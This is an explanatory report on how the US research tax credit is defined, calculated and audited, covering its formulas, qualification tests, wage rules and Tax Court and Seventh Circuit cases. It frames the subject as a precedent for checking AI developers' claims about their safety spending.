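# Research tax credit audits as a precedent for verifying AI safety spending

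## What is a research tax credit, and why compare it with AI safety spending?

A research tax credit is an amount that a company can subtract from its tax bill for spending money on research. The United States has had one since 1981. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, sets out the credit, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, administers it. Several other countries have similar schemes.

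Under all of these credits, the company itself reports how much it spent on research, and it pays less tax if the figure is larger. Nobody from the tax authority watched the work. It may have ended years before anyone checks it, and from outside it can look like ordinary engineering. The authority therefore needs a way to check whether the money went on what the law calls research, and whether the amount is right.

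When an AI developer announces how much it spends on safety, as a sum or as a share of its budget, outsiders are in much the same position as a tax authority reviewing a research credit claim. They cannot see the work, and a larger figure could help the developer's reputation, even if it doesn't lower its taxes. "AI safety spending" here means what a developer says it spends on making AI systems safe, and the term has no agreed legal or accounting definition. This report compares it with research tax credits because tax authorities have a statutory definition of research and more than forty years of arguments over how to apply it.

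### A credit and a deduction

A company pays income tax on its profit. A deductible cost lowers the taxable profit, so at the 21% federal corporate rate, a $1 deduction saves the company 21 cents. A tax credit reduces the tax itself, so $1 of credit saves $1.

Research spending can earn both a deduction and a credit. For tax years that began after 2024, companies may again deduct domestic research costs in full in the year they pay them, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025). For the three years before that, they had to spread the deduction out. A company that spends $10 million on research and deducts all of it saves $2.1 million in tax. Suppose it also earns a credit of $840,000 (calculated below). Congress does not let it keep both in full, so it must either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a credit cut to 79% of its full size. At a 21% tax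 rate, either choice makes the credit worth $663,600. Guenther (2022) reports in *Federal Research Tax Credit* that more than 90% of corporations took the smaller credit in 2014.

A company that owes no income tax cannot collect the credit in cash. It can carry an unused credit back one year or forward up to twenty, and a small, young company can instead apply up to $500,000 a year against its payroll taxes.

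### The company computes, and the company proves

The US research credit works by self-assessment, and no official approves it in advance. The company decides which of its activities were qualified research, meaning work that passes four tests in Section 41 and falls under none of its exclusions. It then adds up the wages, supplies, computer rental and contract research costs that the statute counts as qualified research expenses. It calculates its credit on Form 6765 and files the form with its tax return. If the IRS never examines the return, the company's figure stands. Published totals of research credit claims are therefore the amounts companies requested, and Guenther notes that audits may later reduce them.

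When the IRS examines a claim, the claimant bears the burden of proof. *Substantiation and recordkeeping*, a chapter of the IRS's guide for examiners, states that the taxpayer must "clearly establish full compliance" with every relevant requirement of the statute and the regulations. The company has to keep records that are detailed and usable enough to show that the expenses it claimed were eligible, and the IRS can refuse the credit if it doesn't. Tax practitioners call this substantiation, which means proving, with records or credible testimony, that an expense is eligible and that the amount claimed is correct. An examiner who doubts a claim does not have to show that the work wasn't research, so the company loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

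### From a temporary measure to $36 billion a year

Congress created the credit in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 as a temporary measure due to expire after 1985. The credit was 25% of the amount by which a company's research spending exceeded its average over a base period, normally the three previous years. In 1986 Congress cut the rate to 20% and narrowed the definition of qualifying research. *Research Tax Credit*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the base changed in 1989. Congress replaced the moving three-year average with a ratio, still in the law, of each established company's research spending to its sales between 1984 and 1988.

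With a moving-average baseline, every extra dollar a company spends raises the amount it must exceed in the next three years. A baseline fixed in the 1980s avoids this problem, but it becomes less relevant to the company's present business, and the records behind it get old. In 2006 Congress added a second formula, also based on a three-year average, and let companies choose between the two.

Meanwhile, Congress extended the temporary credit 16 times, often retroactively, leaving only one gap, from mid-1995 to mid-1996. It made the credit permanent in December 2015.

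The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* (December 2025) has the latest official estimates of the research tax credit's cost. Treasury estimates that the government forgoes $36.1 billion in revenue in fiscal year 2025, $36.5 billion in 2026, and a total of $476.9 billion over the ten years to 2035. The estimate for 2009 was $5.6 billion. Congress's own tax staff, the Joint Committee on Taxation, have a similar estimate of $188.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, compared with a total of about $196 billion from Treasury's figures for the same years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) reports that the credit is the second largest corporate tax break by the committee's estimates.

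The data on who claims the research tax credit date from 2013, when corporations with receipts of $250 million or more filed 14% of the claims and accounted for 85% of the money. Most of the money at stake for the IRS is therefore in a fairly small number of large claims.

### Why there is a base, and how the regular formula sets it

Both formulas reward only the part of a company's research spending that exceeds a threshold called the base amount. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) illustrates why with a company that would spend $1,000 on research anyway and spends $100 more because of a 20% credit. A credit on all of its research costs the government $220 for $100 of new research. Limiting the credit to spending above $1,000 reduces that cost to $20 and gives the company the same incentive to spend the extra $100.

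Nobody can observe what a company would have spent on research without the credit, so Congress substituted a calculation. Guenther found no evidence that the result accurately measures that spending.

Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, the regular formula is:

credit = 20% × (this year's qualified research expenses − base amount)

The base amount is the company's "fixed-base percentage" multiplied by its average annual gross receipts (roughly, its sales) over the previous four years. For an established company, the percentage is its qualified research expenses for 1984 to 1988 divided by its gross receipts for those years, with a ceiling of 16%. A newer company starts at 3% and moves in stages to a ratio based on its own early years. The base amount cannot be less than half of the current year's qualified research expenses.

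Guenther works through an invented company with $56 million of research expenses and $1,350 million of receipts in 1984 to 1988, a ratio he rounds to 4%. Its receipts averaged $1,059 million in 2018 to 2021, so its base amount for 2022 is 4% of that, or $42.4 million. It spent $55 million on qualified research in 2022, which exceeds the base amount by $12.6 million and gives a credit of about $2.5 million. The statute calls for two decimal places, which makes the 1980s ratio 4.15% and reduces the 2022 credit by about $300,000, to about $2.2 million.

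Many companies are not subject to this effect, because the minimum base amount overrides the old ratio. A company whose base amount is half of its current expenses earns a 20% credit on the other half, or 10% of its total current expenses. The Congressional Research Service finds that nearly all companies using the regular formula are in that position.

### The simplified formula

The second option, the alternative simplified credit, leaves out sales and the 1980s altogether:

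credit = 14% × (this year's qualified research expenses − half the average of the previous three years)

A company with $10 million of qualified research expenses this year, and an average of $8 million over the previous three years, subtracts half that average, $4 million, from this year's expenses. Its credit is 14% of the remaining $6 million, or $840,000.

If the company had no qualified research expenses in at least one of the three previous years, its credit is instead 6% of the current year's expenses, with nothing subtracted, which here comes to $600,000. This rule would apply to a company that spent $12 million, $12 million and nothing in those years, even though its average is also $8 million.

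Most claimants prefer the simplified formula. In 2014, corporations claimed $7.8 billion under it, 73% more than under the regular one. It is easier to compute and worth more to many companies. Guenther's hypothetical company, for example, would receive $3.6 million from it in 2022. But as with the old moving average, spending more on research now reduces a company's later credits. Each extra dollar of research adds a third of a dollar to the three-year average, and so a sixth of a dollar to the amount subtracted, in each of the next three years. Allowing for that loss, the Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate at about 8%.

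### Old spending needs proof too

Each formula subtracts an amount that depends on the past, so a company can obtain too large a credit by either overstating its current spending or understating its past spending. The following variations on the $10 million example show how much each error adds to the credit.

| Current expenses | Average of previous three years | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
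| $10 million | $8 million | 14% × $6 million | $840,000 |
| $11 million | $8 million | 14% × $7 million | $980,000 |
| $10 million | $6 million | 14% × $7 million | $980,000 |
| $10 million | $8 million, with one year at zero | 6% × $10 million | $600,000 |

Reporting an extra $1 million of research in the current year increases the credit by $140,000, and so does understating the average by $2 million. A company that overstates its research by $1 million every year gains the full $140,000 only in the first year, because the exaggeration then raises its average. After three years, the gain has fallen to $70,000 a year.

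The 6% rule reverses the incentive. A company with no recorded research spending in a recent year benefits from finding some, because even a small qualifying expense in that year would move it to the 14% formula. In the example, that would be worth close to $240,000. An examiner therefore cannot assume that a company's errors about its past spending will all run in one direction.

Congress anticipated that companies might count a type of cost as research now but leave it out of the earlier years. For companies using the regular formula, the Internal Revenue Code requires base-period expenses to be determined on the same basis as current ones, even when the time limit for reopening those earlier tax years has passed. Every claimant must also declare on the current Form 6765 whether it has counted any new category of expense, and if it has, it must adjust the base years to match.

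The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) tells examiners that a company must establish its base-year expenses and may not estimate them by working backwards from recent years. Examiners are to ask whether annual reports from the 1980s support the company's figures for those years. If its research ratio was much lower then than it is today, they are to ask why. They may examine the old ratio less closely where the minimum base amount applies, since correcting the ratio might not change the credit.

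A company can lose its whole credit if it cannot document what it spent on research in the base period. In *Research, Inc. v. United States* (1995), a case under the original moving-average rules, the company had included the cost of what it called special system projects in its current research. It admitted that it had run the same type of project in the base period, but it could not tell the court how much those projects had cost because it had destroyed the documents. The federal district court in Minnesota disallowed the credit because nobody could measure the increase without the earlier figure. The court did not need to find that the current projects were not research.

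Other claimants face the same difficulty simply because so much time has passed. A writer in The Tax Adviser, a journal for tax practitioners, noted in 2010 that many companies' physical records for 1984 to 1988 may no longer exist. In 2009, GAO had suggested that Congress consider abolishing the regular formula, or at least moving its base period forward. GAO reported that Congress had done neither as of February 2026.

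Good records of old costs are not enough, either. Under the IRS guide, a company must also remove from its base years any type of expense that does not qualify today, whatever the law allowed at the time. A company that uses the regular formula may therefore have to apply today's definition of research to projects its engineers completed in 1984.

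## Which activities count as research?

An activity must pass all four tests in Section 41 to count as research. A company applies the tests separately to each business component, meaning each product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention it is trying to create or improve.

The Treasury's regulation on the tests, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* (eCFR), includes an example that passes all four. A food manufacturer sells a product in large shreds and also wants to sell a fine-shred version. No supplier makes a thin enough blade, and the material in the company's current blade breaks when machined thinner. The company systematically tries different designs and materials to find a blade that works. This is qualified research, even though it may add nothing to what is already known about metal.

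### Uncertainty: the Section 174 test

The first test takes its definition from the rules on deducting research costs. For decades those rules were in Section 174 of the tax code, and only research whose costs fell under that section could earn the credit. In 2025 Congress put the restored deduction for domestic research in a new Section 174A. *Research Credits on the Farm*, Tidgren's guide for agricultural businesses, therefore cites Section 174A for the test but defines uncertainty as before. The regulation still cited Section 174 in August 2026, and the court cases below all cite it too.

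Under that definition, the company must have been trying to discover information that would eliminate uncertainty about developing or improving a product. Uncertainty exists if the available information does not establish whether the company can make the product, how to make it, or what its design should be. A company that knows it can build a machine therefore still faces uncertainty if it does not know the right design.

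The company must also have investigated. In *Mark Betz and Christine Betz v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023), the U.S. Tax Court found that one activity met this requirement and another did not. The case concerned Catalytic Products International, which designs equipment that removes harmful fumes from factory air. One customer, a maker of aircraft engine fasteners, wanted its factory to stop giving off visible smoke. Catalytic did not know at what temperatures smoke would appear, so its staff put coated steel samples in the customer's furnace and watched for smoke. The court accepted this as research and development under Section 174.

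On another project, a customer supplied more precise airflow figures and an engineer used them to recalculate the size of a duct. He did not know the answer until he had done the calculation, but he already had all the information he needed. The court held that basic calculations like this are not investigation.

### Technological information

The company must be looking for information that is "technological in nature", which means that the method it uses to find that information relies fundamentally on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. The company can use existing technology and well-known principles, and it does not have to succeed.

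If a tomato grower tests combinations of irrigation and nutrients to make the fruit keep longer, the work would pass because it relies on biology. Testing two labels to see which sells more tomatoes would fail, however carefully the grower runs the comparison.

A patent, other than a design patent, is conclusive evidence that the company discovered technological information intended to eliminate uncertainty. The IRS reminds its examiners that a patent does not prove the rest of the claim.

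### A business component

The company must intend to use what it learns in a new or improved business component that it will sell, lease or license to others, or use in its own business. The shredding blade passes this test because the food manufacturer will use it, even though it will never sell one. A company that studied why metals break, with no product or process in mind, would fail even if the science was excellent.

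According to the IRS guide, companies often put all their research into one broad category in their accounts without identifying what each piece of work was for. They then cannot apply the other tests, which apply to each component separately. A product and the process for manufacturing it are separate components, so research on one does not automatically qualify work on the other.

### A process of experimentation

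Substantially all of the research activities must be elements of a process of experimentation. The company must identify an uncertainty and one or more alternatives that might resolve it, then evaluate those alternatives, for example by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The experimentation must aim for a new or improved function, or better performance, reliability or quality. A company that asks customers which of several shades of green they prefer is comparing alternatives, but the work does not qualify because the regulation excludes matters of style and taste.

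Two examples in the regulation show how similar software projects can get different results. In both, a company writes software to distribute incoming requests among its web servers. One company chooses a standard method, sending requests to each server in turn, without testing any alternative, so its work does not qualify. The other finds that existing methods cannot cope with its rapidly changing traffic, so it designs several new algorithms and tests them systematically, and its work qualifies. Comparing the products of several software vendors and buying the best one does not count as experimentation.

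The process of experimentation test requires the same kind of uncertainty as the Section 174 test but a more structured way of resolving it. One of Catalytic's customers needed equipment that would work in the cold of Edmonton, Canada, and Mark Betz, an owner of Catalytic, emailed a supplier to ask how the gas equipment could meet the specification. The Tax Court found that the uncertainty was real and that the email was an investigation, but not part of a process of experimentation. It cited an earlier appeals court remark that "searching for a place to park a car" would qualify if every step taken to resolve uncertainty were experimentation.

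Experimentation also stops counting as research once it has answered the question. In *George v. Commissioner*, a 2026 Tax Court case that Tidgren describes, a poultry company tested a vaccine combined with an antibiotic on some of its flocks. The court allowed $5.1 million of expenses for 2012 but none for 2013, because the 2012 trial had already resolved the uncertainty.

### What the law excludes

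Section 41 excludes eight kinds of activity:

- research after commercial production of the component has begun
- adapting an existing component to a particular customer's needs
- copying an existing component from the thing itself, its plans or public information
- efficiency surveys, management studies, market research, routine data collection and routine quality testing
- software for the company's own internal use, unless it passes a harder test
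- research outside the United States and its territories
- research in the social sciences, arts or humanities
- research that another person or a government funds, an exclusion that the Tax Court applied to an architecture firm as recently as June 2026, as KPMG (2026) reports.

Commercial production can count as having begun before the company has produced anything for sale. The cut-off for qualified research comes when the component is ready for commercial sale or use, or when it meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements. The regulation also treats trial production runs, tooling up and debugging as coming after the cut-off. The IRS guide suggests that examiners look for the document in which managers approved a product for release. A product and its manufacturing process have separate cut-offs, so a company can finish designing a product and still do qualified research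 on how to make it.

The exclusion for routine quality testing depends on what the company wanted to find out. Testing whether a design is appropriate can be research, whereas testing whether a particular item matches the design is quality control. Catalytic used a dye test on one of its systems. Betz testified that the test was to confirm that a subcontractor was building the system according to the drawings, and the Tax Court treated it as quality control.

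Internal-use software is software for general and administrative functions, such as accounting, payroll or marketing. It qualifies only if it passes the four tests and a "high threshold of innovation" test. To pass the innovation test, the company must expect a substantial and economically significant improvement, such as lower cost or higher speed. It must also commit substantial resources and have substantial doubt, for technical reasons, that it will recover them within a reasonable period. Finally, it must be unable to buy software that would do the job.

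In one of the regulation's examples, a company rewrites an old mainframe program in a newer language. It expects large savings and cannot buy a suitable alternative, but the project fails the harder test because the company is certain it can overcome the technical problems in a reasonable time, and so is not taking enough risk. The harder test does not apply to software that a company develops for use in its qualified research, or to software that lets customers place orders or see data on the company's system.

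Some software serves both the company and outsiders. If the company cannot separate the part that serves outsiders, it may be able to use a safe harbour, a rule under which the IRS accepts a figure computed in a prescribed way. The company can then count 25% of its otherwise qualifying research spending on the software, provided it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of use. If that spending is $50,000, the company can count $12,500.

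The social sciences have no such exception. The exclusion covers economics, business management and the behavioural sciences, so even a psychology experiment with a hypothesis and a control group does not qualify. The exclusion depends on the method of research, not the field that benefits from it. In the IRS guide's examples, it does not affect research into a new formula for artists' paint, but it rules out research into Van Gogh's life.

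### The 80% rule and shrinking back

"Substantially all" means at least 80%. For each business component, the company works out this fraction:

research activities that are elements of a process of experimentation ÷ all research activities

The denominator includes only activities that pass the Section 174 test and fall under no exclusion. Ordinary manufacturing, for example, is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The company can measure activities by cost or on another reasonable basis, such as hours worked, that it applies consistently. A separate 80% rule applies to an individual employee's pay.

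A company that reaches 80% can also count the other 20% of its research activities, but at 79% the component as a whole fails. The Treasury explained in the preamble reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Final Regs on Research and Experimental Expenses* that the Section 174 deduction has no equivalent rule. A project can therefore be deductible as research and still earn no credit.

If a component fails any of the four tests, the company applies them again under the "shrinking-back" rule, first to the component's most significant subset and then to smaller subsets. The company stops when a subset passes or when it reaches the most basic element. For instance, a motorcycle engine might fail as a whole while its new carburettor passes.

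Suppose a company spent $1 million on research activities for a new machine, including $750,000 on experimentation. Most of this work was on the machine's control unit.

| Part of the machine | Research activities | Experimentation | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | 75% | Fails |
| Control unit | $700,000 | $600,000 | 86% | Passes |
| Everything else | $300,000 | $150,000 | 50% | Fails |

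All $700,000 of work on the control unit is qualified research, including the $100,000 that was not experimentation. The $150,000 of experimentation on the rest of the machine does not qualify unless the company can isolate another part that passes by itself.

Near the 80% threshold, a small change in classification can greatly change how much research qualifies. If another $50,000 of the company's research had been experimentation, the full $1 million would have qualified. The company could also reach 80% by showing that $62,500 of its other activities were routine quality testing. Removing that amount from the denominator would leave $750,000 out of $937,500, and all $937,500 would qualify instead of $700,000. An examiner who removes an ineligible activity from a claim can therefore increase the amount that qualifies.

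### Little Sandy Coal and the 11 ships

The leading case on the 80% rule is *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Little Sandy Coal owned Corn Island Shipyard in southern Indiana. For the tax year ending in June 2014, it claimed the credit for designing and building 11 vessels, each the first of its kind for the yard. The IRS refused the whole claim. At trial, the two sides agreed to treat a tanker barge and a floating dry dock as representative of the others.

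The company claimed nearly all the cost of building each vessel as research. For the tanker, it claimed $2,505,491 in production workers' wages and $3,892,142 in supplies. For the dry dock, it claimed $146,109 in wages and $1,943,265 in supplies. It also claimed $609,276 in wages for engineers, managers and draftsmen, which it did not divide among the 11 vessels.

Two estimates supported the claim for wages. An engineering technician reviewed production workers' time records and estimated that 87% of their time on the tanker involved items that differed from those on an earlier tanker. He also testified that 60% was a reasonable estimate of the share of time the lead engineer, Bud Johnson, had spent designing and developing the 11 vessels.

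The Tax Court rejected the claim for all 11 vessels, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. The 87% estimate was of how much of the work went into new parts, whereas the 80% rule concerns how much of the research was experimentation. A welder can spend a week building a new part after the engineers have finished designing it. The appeals court held that novelty is not a reasonable basis for measuring the fraction of research that was experimentation, and it rejected a 2010 Texas district court decision that had relied on the novelty of a shipbuilder's vessels.

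The Seventh Circuit did correct one part of the Tax Court's reasoning, about pilot models. A pilot model is a version of a product built to resolve uncertainty about it, and it can be a full-size, working ship. The Tax Court had reasoned that building a pilot model only supports research, so the builders' wages could go in the bottom of the fraction but never in the top. Even if all $609,276 of the other staff's wages had been for experimentation on the tanker, this gave:

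$609,276 ÷ ($609,276 + $2,505,491) = 19.6%

The Seventh Circuit held that building a pilot model can itself be part of a process of experimentation. The regulation's shredding example does not distinguish between producing the trial blades and testing them. The court also pointed out that the Tax Court's approach would penalise companies with expensive prototypes. A developer of plastic forks could qualify more easily than a developer of cars, just because a trial fork costs less to make.

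The claim still failed after the correction. If the vessels were not pilot models, building them was ordinary production, and the fraction depended entirely on the $609,276. Johnson had also managed payroll, dealt with clients and prepared bids, and the draftsmen had turned other people's designs into drawings. Nobody could tell how much time they had spent on experimentation, or on which vessel. The judges wrote that Section 41 "requires us to walk by sight, not by faith", and they would not take the company's percentages on trust.

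If the vessels were pilot models, the company had to show that it had built them to evaluate alternatives. It relied partly on tests of the finished vessels. One measured how much water the tanker displaced, which indicates how much cargo it can carry, and another checked that the dry dock could sink and rise. The court considered both tests closer to quality control, because they checked whether the vessels met the customer's requirements.

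Some of the shipyard's work might well have qualified. The engineers had redesigned the notch where a tug attaches to the tanker and revised one of the dry dock's side plates five times. But the company had claimed entire vessels and lacked the records to narrow the claim to those parts, so it received no credit for any of the vessels.

### Where ordinary engineering ends

The Seventh Circuit distinguished the uncertainty that makes an activity research from the "generic uncertainty" of building anything, such as not knowing which screws will hold a panel. *Betz* and a later case about hospital engineers apply that distinction to companies that do design work as their everyday business.

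Catalytic claimed a credit of $501,531 for 19 projects in 2014. It argued that the right design for each system was uncertain until the equipment passed tests at the customer's factory, because it might still have to make changes. The IRS replied that the company had long experience with such systems and guaranteed their performance. The Tax Court found that the possibility of changes did not make the whole design uncertain. By the time of the tests, Catalytic had spent tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars on specially sized parts, which would have made no economic sense if it still lacked a basic design.

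Experience can count against a claimant under this approach. One customer's exhaust air contained sand, which can block the equipment, but Catalytic had told the customer that it had designed more than 30 units for that industry. The court concluded that Catalytic already had the information it needed. The test depends on the information available to each company, so the same job might be research for a newcomer that could not get that information.

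The second case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024). Phoenix designs heating, ventilation, electrical, plumbing and fire protection systems for hospitals and laboratories. It claimed $562,798 in credits for 2013 to 2016. The two sides chose three of its more than 200 projects for trial: a psychiatric unit, a new hospital and a university science building.

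Phoenix argued that its six-stage design process resembled the scientific method because its engineers returned to earlier stages when they met a problem. The court looked instead at what the engineers had done on each project. On one, they used their expertise to choose which of two types of ventilation suited the building. When a hospital changed its equipment, they repeated their calculations to check that the electrical system could support the new equipment. The court did not regard either as experimentation.

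Often the client resolved the uncertainty. For example, Phoenix did not know how much ventilation each university laboratory would need, because the university had not yet decided which researchers would work there. The university supplied the missing information by making that decision, and Phoenix did no research to find it.

The hardest activity to classify was the design of a steam pipe for the science building. The pipe would lie in ground at about 50 degrees and carry steam at more than 400 degrees, so it would expand and might rupture. The engineers modelled a design, used software to find the points under most stress, added bends and flexible sections, and reran the software until the model showed no ruptures. Their work was much like an example in the regulation that does qualify, in which a car maker models, tests and refines several designs for a lower bonnet.

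The court rejected the pipe work because the evidence was inadequate, and did not analyse whether this cycle of modelling and revision was experimentation. A witness had named three engineers as the only people who worked on the connection, but the time sheets showed that a draftsman had worked on it too. Other employees had recorded their time under labels as vague as "design", so nobody could tell how much of it they had spent on the pipe. *Phoenix* is therefore weak authority for treating repeated computer modelling as routine engineering. According to Grant Thornton's *Tax court determines no qualified research in judgment sample*, the ruling is also not binding on Phoenix's 235 other projects.

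### Does the IRS demand too much innovation?

Claimants and their advisers complain that the IRS expects more innovation than the law requires. While *Phoenix* was awaiting trial, the law firm Miller Canfield argued in *In a Pending Research Tax Credit Case the IRS Fails to* (2023) that the IRS was departing from the wording of the regulation on the Section 174 test. The Tax Adviser's *The R&D tax credit for architects and engineers* (2025) says the credit remains "maddeningly elusive" for those professions.

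An earlier set of proposed rules, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs on Research Credit Issued*, would have required companies to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in their field. A company could then have lost the credit if experts elsewhere already knew how to solve the problem it was working on. The Treasury dropped this requirement in proposals published in 2001. The IRS explained in the preamble to the final rules that the final rules generally kept those proposals and clarified what counts as a process of experimentation.

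The IRS's 2005 guide for examiners says that the common-knowledge requirement no longer applies. But it also says that a company must show how it identified and evaluated alternatives to pass the experimentation test, not merely that it eliminated an uncertainty. On this view, an examiner who rejects a routine design is objecting to the lack of experimentation rather than demanding a breakthrough.

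The regulation supports the claimants' reading of the law, because it sets no minimum level of innovation except for internal-use software. But the three court cases offer little evidence that companies lose because their products are not innovative enough. Little Sandy Coal argued that its vessels were new, and the court said that novelty was the wrong thing to measure. Catalytic and Phoenix lost mainly because they already had the information they needed, had not experimented to get it, or could not prove that they had experimented.

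The claimants' strongest ground is the Seventh Circuit's statement in *Little Sandy Coal* that "development", as the Section 174 regulation uses the word, "implies an advancement in technology or product concept". The court accepted that the degree of advancement may not matter, but it did not explain how small an advance would be enough. The Tax Court repeated the phrase in *Betz*, which gives examiners some basis for asking whether a company's work advanced anything, although the regulation bases eligibility on the activity, not the level of technological advancement.

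## Whose pay counts?

After a company identifies its qualified research, it must calculate what that research cost. Wages are often the largest part of the claim, according to The Tax Adviser's *The research credit*. Section 41 counts wages only for "qualified services", which means doing qualified research, directly supervising it or directly supporting it.

### Doing, supervising and supporting research

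The definitions are in the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*, a Treasury regulation that gives these examples:

| Service | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Doing research | A scientist conducting laboratory experiments | No example given |
| Direct supervision | A research scientist who directly supervises experiments, even without performing any | A higher-level manager to whom first-line managers report, even one who is a qualified research scientist |
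| Direct support | A secretary typing reports of laboratory results; a laboratory worker cleaning research equipment; a clerk compiling research data; a machinist making part of an experimental model | Payroll staff preparing scientists' salary cheques; an accountant accounting for research expenses; a janitor doing general cleaning in a laboratory; officers supervising financial or personnel matters |

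Whether work counts as direct support depends on how close the task is to the research. Cleaning the equipment used in an experiment counts, but cleaning the laboratory floor does not. The employee's department makes no difference, so a payroll clerk in a research division still doesn't count.

Pay can count for people who directly support either researchers or their first-line supervisors. But the regulation excludes supervision from direct support, so a company cannot count a senior manager's pay by describing oversight as help for the managers below.

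The IRS told its examiners in 2005 that claims for the pay of in-house attorneys, secretaries and supervisors above the first line usually fail. Secretaries' pay can still count, depending on what they typed. The agency also wrote a position paper on whether the pay of technical writers who prepare user manuals could count.

### From a salary to a research expense

Wages here are the taxable pay an employer reports on Form W-2, the annual statement of an employee's earnings. They include bonuses but not untaxed benefits. They can also include the gain an employee makes by exercising a stock option, a right to buy shares at a fixed price.

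In an example from the IRS guide, an employee receives a stock option in 1997 and exercises it in 2003. The work the employee did in 1997 determines whether the gain qualifies, but the company includes the gain in its 2003 expenses. A company's research expenses for one year can therefore include pay for work from six years earlier, and the amount depends on its share price.

Unless the company can show that another method is more appropriate, it calculates each employee's contribution like this:

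research wages = total taxable wages × (time spent on qualified services ÷ time spent on all services)

An engineer who earns $200,000 and spends 60% of the year on qualified services adds $120,000 to the company's research expenses. But if the qualified share reaches 80%, all $200,000 counts. The three kinds of service can be combined, so an engineer who spends 50% of the year on experiments and 30% directly supervising other people's also reaches the threshold.

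The rule means that a company doesn't have to deduct the pay for every staff meeting a full-time researcher attends. It also makes the amount of pay that counts jump when qualified services reach 80% of a person's time. If two engineers each earn $200,000, the one who spends 79% of the year on qualified services has $158,000 of her pay counted, while the one who spends 80% has all $200,000 of his counted. In a 2,000-hour working year, that 20-hour difference adds $42,000 to the company's research expenses, which is worth $5,880 in the first year under the simplified formula.

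Whether an employee reaches the 80% threshold can also depend on which hours are included. The IRS excludes sick leave. An engineer with 1,520 qualified hours out of 2,000 paid hours seems to be at 76%, but if 120 of the paid hours were sick leave, the correct fraction is 1,520 out of 1,880, or 81%, so all of the engineer's pay counts.

Falling just short of 80% reduces the claim less here than under the rule for business components, because a company can still claim 79% of the pay of an engineer at 79%. But the employee rule doesn't make a project qualify if it fails the four tests, so an engineer who spends the entire year on such a project adds nothing to the claim.

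### Moore and the chief operating officer

*Moore v. Commissioner* concerned the pay of Gary Robert, president and chief operating officer of Nevco, a company that makes scoreboards and other equipment for sports venues. Nevco was an S corporation, a type of company whose profits and tax credits pass to its owners, so its sole owner, Gayla Moore, claimed its research credits on the tax return she filed with her husband. For 2014 and 2015, the claim included 65% of Robert's pay.

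Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2023) reports that Robert had a base salary of $85,092 in 2014 and $178,956 in 2015, plus bonuses. Sixty-five percent of his base salary was about $55,000 in 2014 and $116,000 in 2015.

Robert Moore was an engineer by trade and left most of his administrative work to other executives. Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS R&D credit claim* lists the work the Moores relied on. Robert developed a process for designing and building a new scoreboard truss, and proposed a slimmer shot clock. He led the development of a handheld device for operating scoreboards and tested some of its components with the director of engineering. He was also an inventor on a patent connected with a separate product for transmitting scoreboard information. The Moores contended that he spent roughly 50% to 65% of his time on new products, and they used the top of that range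 in their claim.

The IRS was willing to accept the pay of Dave Paslay, the director of engineering, who supervised the engineering department and reported to Robert. But because Paslay reported to Robert, the argument that Robert directly supervised research failed. The Tax Court held in 2023 that Robert was a higher-level manager, whom the regulation excludes. It also found that his work was not direct support, citing the regulation's examples.

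The Moores could still have won credit for research that Robert did himself. The court accepted that he had spent a significant part of his time developing products, but some product development is not qualified research. The Moores' percentage included, for example, time he had spent specifying what a new product must do, which does not qualify. The court could not separate that time from the rest, so it allowed none of his pay.

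The Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in April 2024. Judge Easterbrook wrote in the opinion, available on FindLaw as *Scott Moore and Gayla Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, that the IRS agreed Robert had spent a lot of time conducting or supervising research. But nobody could answer "was it qualified?" or "how much?" Nevco's payroll records showed how long people worked but not what they did. Easterbrook called the lack of written records "a big problem", and added that Robert could not even estimate how much of his research involved experimentation. The Moores lost because they had the burden of proof.

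The appeals court treated this as a finding of fact, which it would overturn only for a clear error. It did not discuss the Tax Court's rulings on supervision and support. *Moore* therefore does not rule out counting an executive's pay in other cases.

Grant Thornton regards the case as largely one of inadequate documentation and suggests that the credit would have survived with better proof. But that proof would have had to show how much of the work was experimentation. A diary showing that Robert spent exactly 65% of his hours on new products would have established only how much product development he did.

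### The dispute over senior managers

The GAO reported in 2009 that insufficient guidance had led to disputes between companies and the IRS over several definitions, including indirect supervision. The regulation fits a company with several layers of management, where researchers report to a first-line manager who reports to someone further from the work. In a flatter company, engineers may report straight to the chief executive, who is then their first-line manager. The time the executive spends supervising their research can count.

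The result can seem arbitrary. If Nevco had had no director of engineering and its engineers had all reported to Robert, he could have met the definition of a direct supervisor without knowing any more about their work. He would still have needed to show how much time he spent supervising qualified research.

Some executives do research themselves. Counsel Stack's *Suder v. Comm'r* describes Eric Suder, the chief executive of ESI, who spent most of his time thinking of new products and improvements. He personally tested the company's products, was an inventor on 13 patents, and left daily management mainly to ESI's president. The Tax Court held that ESI had substantiated its research expenses, as Tax Notes' *Tax Court Finds Claimed Research Credits Were Excessive* (2014) records. But it also found Suder's wages unreasonably high and substituted a lower figure, so ESI could not count all of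 his pay.

In a small company, the owners may be the main researchers. The Tax Adviser describes *Fudim*, a 1994 case about a married couple developing a way to make plastic objects with ultraviolet light and liquid polymers. They kept no time records, but estimated that they spent at least 80% of their time on qualified services. The Tax Court accepted the estimate because employees' testimony, patents and scientific articles supported it. It rejected the time claimed for their daughter, which no records supported.

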